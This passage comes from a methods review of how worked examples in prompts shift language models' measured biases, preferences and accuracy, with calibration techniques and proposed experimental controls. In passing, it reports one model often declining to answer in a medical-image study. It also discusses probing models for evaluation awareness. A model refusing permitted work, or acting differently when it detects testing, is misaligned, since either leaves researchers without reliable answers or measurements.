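- 58.0% after one "Yes" and three "No"

Extra "Yes" labels made the judge far more lenient, but extra "No" labels didn't make it stricter. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already tended to answer "Yes", so the "No" labels had to overcome that tendency first.

If this holds more widely, researchers can't cancel the bias by testing opposite imbalances and averaging the results. The average of 86.0% and 58.0% is 72%, well above the 55% from balanced examples. But the study had only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three "Yes" labels also contained a different mix of questions. With a single example in the prompt, measured accuracy on the first dataset ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which of five examples was used.

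### Moving every correct answer to one letter

The examples in the invented risk question all have the answer "A". Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, tested the same pattern on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. They used 200 computer science questions, half at high-school level and half at college level, with the five standard examples for each level. They swapped the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always A, then repeated the test with B, C and D. The examples remained correct because only the position of the answer changed.

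The change significantly affected the accuracy of smaller models and had some effect on larger ones, though even the largest in the study had only about 8 billion parameters.

The drop in accuracy probably understates how often the models copied, because some copied letters happen to be right. Suppose a model would normally answer 45% of questions correctly, but copies the letter from the examples in a fifth of its replies. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, its accuracy falls only to 41%.

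When measuring a preference, copying can have a much larger effect. If the certain payment is always option A, as in the invented risk question, every copied "A" counts as a cautious choice. A model that chooses A in 53% of replies without examples would then choose it in

(1 − h) · 0.53 + h

of replies with them, where h is the share of replies in which it copies. Copying in 47% of replies would be enough to produce the 75% in the invented case, with no change in the model's attitude to risk.

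## Whether examples change measured heuristics and biases

Most of the evidence that models copy labels comes from classification tasks with a known right answer, but behavioural researchers usually study tendencies, such as which shortcut a model takes or which way it leans when several answers are defensible. Seven studies offer evidence on whether worked examples change these tendencies. Three found large changes, three found little or no change, and one is hard to classify because every prompt in its main experiments contained examples.

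### Studies that found large changes

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, asked models to predict how real people had answered surveys, given details such as a person's age and gender. In one test, the model predicted how people in the National Household Travel Survey had travelled on a particular day. The researchers changed only the answers shown in the worked examples and counted how often the model then chose option 2:

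- 82.38% of the time when every example had the answer "option 2"
- 80.01% when they picked the examples at random
- 57.76% when no example had the answer "option 2"

The highest and lowest figures differ by 24.62 points in how often the model chose option 2, not in its accuracy. The test had no zero-shot condition, so we can't tell which of the three figures is closest to the model's default, and Zhao and colleagues don't name the model they used. Compared with random examples, filling the prompt with examples of option 2 added about 2 points, while leaving them out removed about 22. Random examples may already have contained option 2 often enough to produce most of the effect. The model still chose option 2 more than half the time when the prompt contained no example of it, so the examples did not limit the model to the answers they showed.

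*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues* (Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb, 2026) compares prompts with no examples to prompts with 60. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash written dialogues between 153 undergraduates and a chatbot, and asked the models to classify each student as Active or Reflective, Sensing or Intuitive, and Sequential or Global. The reference labels came from a questionnaire the students had filled in. The researchers don't claim that learning styles are fixed traits, and the categories matter here only because they show which labels the models favour.

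The paper reports how many students in each group the models classified correctly. From those counts we can work out how often each model used each label:

| Label | Questionnaire | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 60 examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 74.5% | 81.0% | 98.7% | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| Sequential | 64.1% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
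| Active | 52.3% | 20.3% | 64.1% | 96.7% | 89.5% |

GPT-4o already favoured "Sensing" without examples, and adding them made it choose "Sensing" almost every time. It correctly identified 11 of the 39 Intuitive students without examples and none with examples. The examples also switched its preference from "Reflective" to "Active". Gemini's preferences shifted less and never reversed.

The mix of labels in the examples may explain part of this. Zamanifard and colleagues drew the examples at random and checked that they represented each category as evenly as the student population allowed, so "Sensing" was probably the more common label. Majority-label bias would push GPT-4o towards "Sensing" and pull the "Active" share towards half, because the two labels in that pair were almost equally common. However, this bias doesn't explain why Gemini changed so much less.

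The third large change appears in models that process images as well as text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to pictures that contradict what they have learned to expect. When shown a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs are visible, models often answer "2". The five tasks were counting legs, naming colours, naming shapes, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Each task compared pictures that fit the usual pattern with edited pictures that break it. Prompts contained 0 to 32 examples, with the labels balanced wherever possible.

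Write A_fit for accuracy on pictures that match the expectation and A_break for accuracy on pictures that contradict it. One measure of how far a model relies on its expectations is then

reliance = A_fit − A_break.

In Qwen3-VL 235B, 16 examples raised A_fit by 2.9 points and A_break by 27.2, so reliance fell by 24.3 points. In Qwen3-VL 32B, A_fit fell by 1.6 points and A_break rose by 15.1, so reliance fell by 16.7 points.

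Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could often already see the right answer, and that the examples kept the models' expectations from overriding it. This is a good reason to use examples when testing what a model can see. But a researcher measuring how often a model answers from its expectations instead of the picture has reason to leave the examples out, because they remove much of that bias.

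The examples may also have taught the models to expect edited pictures, since they included both ordinary and edited ones where possible. With 16 examples, accuracy at counting legs on ordinary animals fell by 6.3 points in the 235-billion-parameter model and 7.0 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers link this drop to the models' unreliable counting, but a model that had come to expect animals with the wrong number of legs might make the same mistakes.

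### When the examples include "Unsure"

In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) asked models questions such as whether a fake crowd is still a crowd. The models answered on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes", with "Unsure" in the middle. Each prompt in the main experiments contained five examples, one for each rating. The example for "Unsure" was whether a small ladder is still useful. Ross and colleagues considered this comparable to the human study, in which participants saw three of the examples during training.

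Models given the same five examples answered "Unsure" at very different rates. For 28 phrases presented without any context, people chose "Unsure" 12.8% of the time. The rate was 100% for the base version of Llama 2 13B and 0% for its chat version, 61.5% for the base version of Llama 2 70B and 23.1% for its chat version, and 0% for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. Recency bias probably doesn't explain the high rates, since the answer in the last example was "Probably yes".

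Every model saw the examples, so these rates don't show whether the examples caused the "Unsure" answers. Frequent "Unsure" answers can still distort a score, however. In another experiment, each phrase came with a short story that settled the answer, so "Unsure" counted as wrong. Llama 2 70B Chat scored lower than the 13-billion-parameter version, and Ross and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's frequent use of "Unsure". When they used a more lenient measure that accepted ratings close to the human average, the larger model scored higher. If examples lead a model to answer "Unsure" more often, a strict scoring rule will count those answers as failures to understand.

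### Studies that reported little change

Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, came closest to asking whether examples create the heuristics that researchers measure. Their models solved arithmetic problems one step at a time. A typical problem says how many apples Peggy has, how many more Walter has than Peggy, and how many more Judy has than Walter, then asks for Judy's total. The researchers added an irrelevant sentence, called a distractor, and counted how often the model used it. They tested three heuristics:

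- word overlap, where the distractor mentions a name from the question, as in "Judy's mother"
- position, where the distractor comes early in the problem
- negation, where the distractor contains "not", which models tend to avoid

All the prompts contained four worked examples. In an appendix, the researchers rewrote the examples to encourage each heuristic and measured the use of distractors again. Encouraging the first two heuristics should raise the figures below, while encouraging models to avoid negation should lower them:

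| Model | Word overlap | Position | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 42.3% → 41.0% | 12.0% → 14.0% | 4.3% → 5.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.7% → 82.0% | 33.0% → 93.3% | 41.7% → 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.0% → 11.7% | 49.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | about 0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Aoki and colleagues report no significant change for PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and conclude that the heuristics don't merely imitate the examples. The PaLM 2 results support this conclusion, as do GPT-4's results for word overlap and position, where its use of distractors could have risen substantially but didn't. GPT-4's negation result is not evidence either way, because the rate was zero and couldn't fall.

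The null result for GPT-3.5 is less convincing. Its use of early distractors fell by 14 points after examples meant to increase it. If each condition contained 300 problems, as in the paper's other artificial datasets, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the new examples probably did affect GPT-3.5, though not through imitation. Llama 2 moved in the direction the examples encouraged on all three heuristics, including by 60 points on position.

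The experiment also compares two sets of examples and has no condition without examples. In the version of the task based on grade-school word problems, the standard examples show the model how to ignore distractors. One mentions the hourly wage of Julie's mother in a problem about how many pages Julie has left to read, and the solution doesn't use the wage. If the standard examples for the artificial problems did the same, the starting figures in the table may understate how often the models use heuristics without guidance.

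*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) included a zero-shot condition. The study concerned generics, which are generalisations such as "birds fly" that remain true despite exceptions. If we know that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, we can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, unless we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The researchers tested 28 models on 15 widely accepted patterns of this kind of reasoning and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers.

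Adding examples made little difference to most of the best models. Of the seven that scored above 90% without examples, six changed by less than 3 points, and the seventh, Claude 3 Opus, fell from 96.5% to 89.7%. But the ten models that scored below 60% without examples all improved when given them, by 14.6 points on average, and Llama 2 7B improved by 28.7.

Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked models to propose a hypothesis about what separates two groups, such as real and fake hotel reviews or funny and unfunny Reddit posts. They then measured how accurately the model could sort new cases with that hypothesis. In the simplest version of the procedure, GPT-4o's best hypotheses averaged 68.56% accuracy when it had seen 30 labelled examples and 68.62% when it had seen none. Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did about as well without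 examples.

Swapping the two groups' labels, or showing examples from only one group, usually changed GPT-4o's accuracy by less than 3 points. Liu and colleagues ran a small case study to find out why. They gave GPT-4o six texts presented as positive and asked it to describe what they had in common. When up to five of the texts were actually negative, the model tended to leave those out and cite only the positive ones as support. It seems to have relied on its existing concept of a positive text and ignored the examples that didn't fit.

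### Accuracy can stay the same while choices move

The results are easier to reconcile once we separate accuracy from the share of answers that go to each option. Take two equally common labels, A and B. Let R_A be the fraction of A cases that a model labels correctly, and R_B the same for B. Then

accuracy = (R_A + R_B) / 2

share answering A = (R_A + 1 − R_B) / 2.

If examples raise R_A and lower R_B by the same amount, accuracy doesn't change, but the share of A answers rises by that amount.

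This is almost exactly what happened when GPT-4o judged Active and Reflective students. Giving it 60 examples raised its success rate on Active students from 28.8% to 68.8% and lowered it on Reflective students from 89.0% to 41.1%. Overall accuracy fell only from 58% to 56%, so a comparison of accuracy alone would miss the 44-point rise in the share of students it called Active.

In Zhao and colleagues' survey study, adding five examples barely changed average accuracy across multiple-choice questions, from 44.54% to 45.32%. But in their travel test, changing which answers the examples showed moved the share choosing option 2 by more than 24 percentage points. Averaging over models also hides changes in individual models. On a dataset about social media use, five examples raised LLaMA 3.0-8B's accuracy from 38.7% to 71.0%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by less than one percentage point.

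Of the three studies that reported little change, the ones on generics and on hypotheses relied mainly on accuracy. On hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues found that swapping the labels lowered accuracy by only about 4.5 points but affected nearly half of the predictions. As with the errors on grade-school mathematics problems, the average can stay stable while many answers change. It is harder to explain Aoki and colleagues' results this way, because the researchers counted how often a model used a distractor.

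Measuring at temperature 0 can also hide a large change in a model's preferences or exaggerate a small one. Zamanifard and colleagues, Aoki and colleagues, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken (in the results above) all used temperature 0, so each model always gave its most probable reply. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and examples raise the probability of one from 10% to 40%. At temperature 0, the model gives the other answer both times, so the experiment records no change. A smaller rise, from 45% to 55%, would reverse the recorded answer.

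### How strong the prior is

Perhaps examples change answers only when a model has no strong default. The Bayesian account predicts something close to this, because multiplying an answer's odds by a given factor changes its probability much less when that probability starts near 0% or 100%. If examples multiply the odds by four, a probability of 50% rises to 80%, but a probability of 95% rises only to 98.7%.

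A small change in percentage points near the top of a scale can be a large change in odds. In the study of generics, examples improved Llama 2 7B's odds of a correct answer from about 1 to 1 to about 4 to 1, a factor of 3.8. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by 6.8 points, which reduced its odds from 27.7 to 1 to 8.7 to 1, a factor of 3.2, and almost tripled its errors. The examples therefore changed the two models' odds by similar factors, although Llama's change was four times as large in percentage points. The comparison is rough because each score averages many kinds of question. Some small changes are also small in odds, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds improved by a factor of only 1.2.

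The hypothesis study gives some direct support for the role of the prior. Of the five tasks, GPT-4o's hypotheses without examples were least accurate on the hotel reviews, where swapped labels also did the most damage. They averaged 57.0% accuracy there, compared with 72.4% for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. A model with a weak prior about what fake reviews look like should be more easily swayed by misleading examples, though one task out of five is weak evidence for this.

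The image study seems to point the other way, because a few examples overturned expectations strong enough to make the models miscount legs. But a picture of a three-legged peacock is itself evidence for "3", so the examples only need to make the model rely on it. With swapped labels, nothing else in the prompt supports the answers in the examples. The effect of examples thus depends on both the strength of the model's prior and how much the rest of the prompt favours the alternative. In a choice between a certain payment and a gamble, the rest of the prompt favours neither answer, so a few examples could substantially change the choices of a nearly indifferent model.

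### Labels to copy and rules to follow

Examples can supply an answer to copy or a rule to apply, and the studies differ in which they offered. In the travel survey, the examples contained the option that the researchers counted. In the hypothesis study, the model had to write a sentence describing a pattern, so it had no label to copy. This may be why examples from only one group did so little harm there, while eight matching labels were enough to determine a model's answer in the "dog" and "cat" experiments.

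In-context examples can change a measurement even when the model has no label to copy. Aoki and colleagues varied the names and numbers in their problems, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating an answer. To follow the rewritten examples, it had to infer something like "use the sentence that comes first", and Llama 2 13B apparently did. Wang and colleagues balanced their labels, so a model gained nothing by repeating the most common one, but their examples still changed accuracy by 27 points.

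Balancing the labels is a limited safeguard, because the examples can use the letters A and B equally often while the answer in every example is still the certain payment. If half the answers are the gamble instead, the model may infer that the asker expects an even split.

### Model size and training

In most of the text studies, examples affected smaller and older models more. Examples that encouraged a heuristic changed the behavior of Llama 2 13B but not GPT-4, and the weakest models improved most on generics. These results do not show that current models are immune.

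The image study found the opposite. When 16 examples accompanied pictures of objects facing unusual directions, accuracy rose by 39.8 points in the 235-billion-parameter model and fell by 11.5 points in the 8-billion one. The smaller models' gains were also less concentrated on pictures that broke the usual pattern. Shuffling the labels in the examples made little difference to the small models, which suggests they barely used the examples' content.

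One possible explanation for these findings is that larger models are less prone to mindless copying and better at working out what the examples have in common. If so, a frontier model might ignore four examples that happen to share the letter A, yet respond strongly to four that share an attitude to risk. None of the seven studies tests this prediction directly. The learning-style results are also a reason not to rely on size alone, because 60 examples reversed one of GPT-4o's preferences even though it was much more capable than Llama 2.

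The effect of examples depends on a model's training as well as its size, as the contrast between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B shows. The effect can also differ between two versions of a model with the same name. In the study of generics, examples raised the accuracy of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o by 16.3 points and lowered that of the August 2024 version by 0.7. Researchers who tested only the August version might have concluded that examples don't affect GPT-4o.

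### Preferences in current models

None of the seven studies measures a model's own preferences. The survey study comes closest, but its models predict people's choices, and the researchers score those predictions against real responses. The other studies measure perception, classification or reasoning. A tendency to use the first sentence of a problem or to rely on an expectation about peacocks resembles a bias in decision-making, but it isn't the same as a preference for safe payments.

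Most of the models tested are also old. Zamanifard and colleagues published in 2026 but tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Wang and colleagues tested newer open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, but only on questions about pictures. The comparison of prompts about "this" and "that" included newer models such as GPT-5.1, but most of the differences could be noise.

A direct test could be small. A researcher needs about 390 independent replies to each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in how often a model takes the certain payment, at the usual 5% significance level. That would cover only one set of examples, and a more general answer would require many sets, including some that favour the gamble.

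## Experimental controls that separate the effect of examples

In the invented risk case, four examples with the answer "A" raise the share of replies choosing the certain payment from 53% to 75%. The prompt with these examples also shows how to format a reply, adds text before the question, repeats the letter A, and shows someone taking the safe option four times. An experimental control is an extra condition that changes only some of these features, so that a researcher can tell which ones changed the answers.

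### Controls without examples

In the personality tests, earlier questions and answers changed the scores. Starting a new conversation for every question prevents this, but putting several test questions in one prompt to save money causes a similar problem.

Researchers can use several zero-shot wordings to test whether the examples matter more than ordinary changes of phrasing. If ten wordings produce a given answer between 50% and 56% of the time, a rise of 22 points after four examples is large. If they produce it between 35% and 70% of the time, the same rise could have come from rewording the question.

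A format instruction such as "Reply with one letter" tests whether the examples helped only by showing what a reply should look like, as in the toxicity experiment.

Replacing the examples with neutral text of about the same number of tokens tests whether the answers changed just because the prompt was longer or because other text came before the question. The neutral turn in the conditional-bias study served a similar purpose. No passage is neutral for every question, so it's safer to use several on different subjects.

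### Controls with examples

Examples from an unrelated task show the format without giving any information about risk. The prompt could contain four questions about which of two cities is further north, laid out like the gambles and answered with a letter. Each letter should be correct equally often, since even a dummy example with the answer "C" made Llama 2 more likely to output C as its first token. Geography questions also have right answers, so they may make the prompt look like an exam. Questions of taste, such as a choice between two colours, avoid this.

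Balanced and reversed labels show whether the answers follow the examples' labels. In a choice between a certain payment and a gamble, each label carries both a letter and a choice, and the researcher can vary them separately:

| Letters in the examples | Choices in the examples | What a shift from the balanced set suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Half certain payment, half gamble | The model copies the letter |
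| Half A, half B | Always the certain payment | The model follows the cautious choices |
| Half A, half B | Always the gamble | The model follows the risky choices |
| Half A, half B | Half certain payment, half gamble | (The balanced set) |

The certain payment should be option A in half the test questions, so that a model copying the letter from its examples isn't mistaken for a cautious one. Each one-sided set of examples should be compared separately with the balanced set. Averaging the results from the two opposite sets works only if both shift the model's answers equally, and in the study of a model judging video answers the shifts were unequal.

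Randomly drawing and ordering several sets of examples rules out one unusual set or order as the cause of the result. If results vary between sets with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is still about 6 points with three random sets, but falls to about 2 with 20.

Varying the number of examples helps separate the effects of their format from those of their content. A model can learn a simple reply format from one or two examples, so an effect that keeps growing up to eight or sixteen examples probably has another cause.

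Varying the number of examples can create a problem if the labels alternate, because an odd number of examples then contains one extra copy of a label and ends with it. Guo and Yuan found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "true" 79 to 91% of the time after even numbers of alternating examples (ten or more), but 28 to 44% after odd numbers. The prompts with an odd number of examples contained the extra "true", so the model moved away from the more frequent and more recent label. Using an even number of examples keeps the labels balanced, and starting half the prompts with each label stops the same one from always coming last.

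Together, these conditions can divide up the original 22 points. In this invented continuation of the risk case, every prompt after the first includes the format instruction, and the certain payment is option A in the test question, as before:

| Prompt | Takes the certain payment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53% | |
| Format instruction added | 56% | +3 |
| Neutral text added | 55% | −1 |
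| Unrelated examples instead of neutral text | 58% | +3 |
| Balanced examples about gambles instead | 61% | +3 |
| Examples that always take the certain payment, letters balanced | 70% | +9 |
| Examples that always take the certain payment, always A | 75% | +5 |

The one-sided choices and letters account for 14 of the 22 points, but this split depends partly on the order of the steps. If an instruction and an example can each fix the same formatting problem, the improvement counts toward whichever the researcher adds first.

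### Six recent models with 0, 3 and 10 examples

*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) used several of these controls on recent models. Its benchmark contains 50 English news articles in which annotators marked nine kinds of "cognitive bias triggers", or passages likely to set off a bias in a reader, such as authority bias, where someone's credentials take the place of evidence. The models had to identify which triggers an article contained and then find the passages.

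Each model received 0, 3 or 10 annotated articles as examples, with the same system prompt, definitions and output format. The researchers drew each set of examples at random three times. They ran the zero-shot condition six times, because replies varied even at temperature 0. A single zero-shot run could have made some of this variation look like an effect of examples.

The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses a trigger or reports one that isn't there. A perfect score is 1.

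| Model | Naming triggers: 0 examples | 3 | 10 | Finding passages: 0 examples | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.543 | 0.637 | 0.679 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.216 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.680 | 0.153 | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.448 | 0.543 | 0.654 | 0.060 | 0.123 | 0.178 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.685 | 0.144 | 0.184 | 0.212 |
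| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.636 | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.170 |

By the same measures, the two annotators' agreement with each other was 0.745 for naming triggers and 0.502 for finding passages.

Ten examples significantly improved four models at naming triggers, but not GPT-5.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. They improved every model except Mistral at finding passages. With three examples, only Claude and DeepSeek improved significantly at naming triggers, and no model did on the passage scores in the table, so testing only three examples would have missed most of the effect.

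The examples also narrowed the gap between the models that were best and worst at naming triggers, from 0.18 without examples to 0.05 with ten. Examples are useful for finding out what models can do, but here they removed most of the difference that a researcher comparing the models' defaults would want to measure.

The study leaves open some other explanations for the higher scores. Prompt length could have had an effect, because the articles average about 750 words, so ten of them add thousands of words to the prompt, and the study did not test neutral text of that length. The examples could also have taught the models how common each trigger is. One trigger, the repetition of a claim until it seems true, appears in 45 of the 50 articles, so a model could score well on it by reporting it every time. That can't be the whole explanation, because a score that weights all nine triggers equally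 also rose in every model, by 0.04 to 0.16.

Even with ten examples, the models often reacted to surface cues. On average they labeled 39 articles as having negativity bias, compared with 23 in the reference annotations, often because a passage contained negative words.

Fettach and De Bie measured whether models can detect what might bias a reader, not whether the models themselves are biased, so their results can't show whether ten examples would change how often a current model takes a guaranteed payment. Their design would suit that question if it also included one-sided examples and neutral text.

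### Three ways to vary the examples

Changing the number of examples often changes the mix of labels too. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) separated these two factors and added a third, the mix of labels within each demographic group. The study asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether photographs showed malignant skin lesions and whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung.

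One experiment kept the number of examples fixed and raised the share labelled positive. The models answered "positive" more often, mostly in proportion to that share.

In another, they again kept the number fixed but made positive labels more common in one group than in the other. With g for the group, they tested whether a difference in the labels,

P(label positive | g = 1) − P(label positive | g = 0),

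produced the same kind of difference in the models' answers. It usually did. The gap in answers between patients with light and dark skin reached about 30 percentage points, while the gap between men and women on the X-rays was closer to 10. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models could follow the pattern more easily for skin tone because they could see it. The models identified skin tone accurately but were much less accurate at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray.

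Finally, they gave both groups the same mix of labels, matched that mix to the test set, and changed only the number of examples. Without examples, GPT-4o called lesions malignant at nearly the same rate in both groups. As the number of examples grew, it began calling them malignant about 10 points more often for patients with dark skin. Gemini started with a gap of about 20 points, which narrowed slightly. On the X-rays, neither model's gap changed much.

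GPT-4o's F1 score improved for dark-skinned patients and worsened for light-skinned patients, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both. The skin tone shown in the examples therefore doesn't explain the changes.

These results show why balancing the labels overall isn't enough. In a study of gambles, the certain payment could be the chosen answer in half the examples overall but in every example with large sums. The model might then learn to be cautious when the stakes are high. Researchers should balance the choices for each value of any feature the model could detect, such as the size of the sums or whether the question mentions losses.

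The study has weaknesses as a measurement of defaults. Xu and colleagues put several test questions in each prompt, so one question could influence the answer to another. The skin test set had only 52 images per group, so a 10-point gap is about five images. They also left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of some comparisons because it often declined to answer. All three models are now old.

### Contextual calibration

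If a researcher already has answers from a prompt with examples, a correction can try to remove the examples' influence afterwards. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced along with their findings on label biases in GPT-3, works as follows:

1. Keep the examples and replace the test question with a content-free input such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each permitted answer.
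3. Ask the real question after the same examples and divide each answer's probability by the one from step 2.
4. Rescale the results so that they sum to one.

With ∅ for the content-free input, the calibrated probability is

q(y) = [p(y | x, D) / p(y | ∅, D)] / Σ_y′ [p(y′ | x, D) / p(y′ | ∅, D)].

When the prompt contained one negative and one positive film review as examples, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. An unbiased model should give 50%, so the method treats the excess as bias and removes it from the other answers.

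In machine learning, a model is usually called well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct (Wang, 2023, *Calibration in Deep Learning*). Contextual calibration instead corrects for a model's baseline bias, much like zeroing a kitchen scale before weighing something.

Suppose a prompt with examples gives A a probability of 0.60 on the real question and 0.70 on the content-free one. For A, dividing gives 0.60/0.70 ≈ 0.86. For B, it gives 0.40/0.30 ≈ 1.33. After rescaling,

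q(A) = 0.86 / (0.86 + 1.33) ≈ 0.39.

The correction has turned a majority for A into a majority for B, but it may have removed too much. Suppose A is the certain payment, and the content-free question keeps the words "certain payment" and "gamble" but leaves out the sums. If the model gives A 0.60 on this question without any examples, it already leans towards the certain payment. Full calibration would then remove that tendency along with the examples' influence.

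To remove only the examples' influence, we can compare odds. On the content-free question, the examples raised the odds of A from 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 to 0.70/0.30 ≈ 2.33, a factor of about 1.56. Dividing the real question's odds of 1.5 by this factor gives about 0.96, or a probability of 0.49. With L for the log odds of A, the calculation is

L(corrected) = L(x, D) − [L(∅, D) − L(∅)].

This illustration assumes that the examples shift the log odds by the same amount for the real question and the content-free question. The researcher can check this by asking the real question without examples. If the assumption holds, the answer should be close to 0.49. If it is 0.60, the examples shifted the answer to the content-free question but not to the real one, and the correction has introduced an error.

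Calibration is more useful as a diagnostic than as a replacement for zero-shot measurement, since this check requires the zero-shot answer anyway. A mismatch with that answer suggests that the examples changed how the model handled the question itself, perhaps by clearing up a misreading.

Removing the model's own leanings was useful to Zhao and colleagues because they wanted better classification. On the task with 14 equally common topics and no examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7%. All of that gain came from correcting for the question format and the model's existing preferences for some labels. A researcher who used calibration when measuring preferences would remove part of what they wanted to measure.

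The choice of content-free input matters too. With one example, accuracy on film reviews rose from 66.5% to 69.1% when the input was "the" and to 79.4% when it was "the man." A researcher can use accuracy to compare inputs here, but not when measuring a preference, which has no correct answer.

### Limits of calibration and a newer method

Calibration often fails when the examples have a strong effect. In the fixation study, where all the examples had the same label, Liu reports that a 40-percentage-point gap remained after calibration. Guo and Yuan tested contextual calibration on 45 conditions in which a model gave nearly every question the same label, and it fixed 16 of them.

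Another method, batch calibration, subtracts the average result over all the test questions. It restored an even split of labels in all 45 conditions and restored accuracy in 36 of them. The method is appropriate when the researcher knows that the correct labels are evenly split. When the questions measure a preference, it could hide the finding, because a model that takes the certain payment every time could appear to take it about half the time.

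In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the influence of each example separately. They measure each example's "surprise", which is how unexpected its label is given its question and all the earlier examples. This is the same measure as the surprisal in the study of idioms and metaphors. With natural logarithms, a label the model gave a 90% chance has a surprise of about 0.1, and one it gave a 10% chance has about 2.3.

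On the Bayesian account, the less probable an example is under the model, the more it may change the model's inference about the task. When the researchers inserted new examples into fixed prompts on four tasks, less probable labels did tend to shift the model's later answers further towards those labels.

They then trained a small neural network to turn the sequence of surprises into a correction for each possible answer. Across eight classification datasets with three examples per prompt, average accuracy changed as follows:

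| Model | No correction | Contextual calibration | Surprise calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.11% | 72.82% | 78.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.42% | 78.20% | 80.96% |

Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's average. Its effect on the larger model ranged from a gain of almost 13 points on one task to a loss of almost 6 on another. Surprise calibration was more reliable, though its benefit may not always come from the size of the surprise. On the MNLI dataset, the smaller model did slightly better when the network received only the direction of each surprise.

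The network also learns its correction from questions with known answers, so surprise calibration can't correct a measured preference unless the researcher first decides what the model ought to prefer.

### Internal activations depend on the prompt too

Researchers might hope to avoid these problems by looking inside the model. In one common method, they run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in some concept, then subtract the average internal activity for one set from the average for the other. The result, called a direction, is supposed to represent the concept. They can then measure how well it separates new cases.

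Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this method on evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that a model recognizes it is being tested. He paired each of six texts that framed the prompt as a test with each of six that framed it as ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs, and left the task text unchanged.

Directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). Directions built from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. The choice of pair also changed whether the score tended to rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

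Testing more questions would not solve this problem. In Noël's analysis, the reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(kn)),

where k is the number of wordings and n the number of sets of questions. The term σ_m² is the real variation between models, σ_mw² and σ_mi² measure how far models respond differently to different wordings and questions, and σ_res² is what remains. Increasing n shrinks the question term but leaves the wording term alone. With a single wording, reliability could reach only 0.021 however many questions he used. With unlimited wordings and the original questions, it could reach 0.541.

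A reliability of 0.80 is conventionally considered good. Noël estimates that reaching it would take about nine wordings if the real differences between models were as large as published results imply. With the differences he measured in the Qwen2.5 models, no number of wordings would be enough.

These figures show that internal measurements need the same controls as written answers. They come from a few small models and one internal measurement, so we can't use them to estimate how many wordings a study of gambles needs.

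### A protocol for measuring one heuristic

A study of whether a model favours certain payments could proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting data, choose a baseline prompt and the largest change that still counts as negligible, such as 10 percentage points.
2. Write about ten zero-shot wordings with a short format instruction. Use many different gambles, and put the certain payment first half the time.
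3. Ask each question in a fresh context, and include some questions with only one sensible answer to check that the model understands the task.
4. Repeat the questions after neutral text and after unrelated examples of the same length.
5. Repeat them after two, four and eight balanced examples, with many random draws and orders.
6. Add examples that always show the certain payment and others that always show the gamble, with the letters balanced in both.
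7. Report how often the model chose each option in every condition, with the uncorrected results beside any calibrated ones. Count refusals and unreadable replies separately.

The tendency counts as a stable default if the model favours the same option under every zero-shot wording, and if the format instruction, neutral text, unrelated examples and balanced examples all change that option's share by less than the chosen margin. The 90% confidence interval for each difference should lie entirely within the margin. A lack of statistical significance isn't enough, because a small study can miss a large effect.

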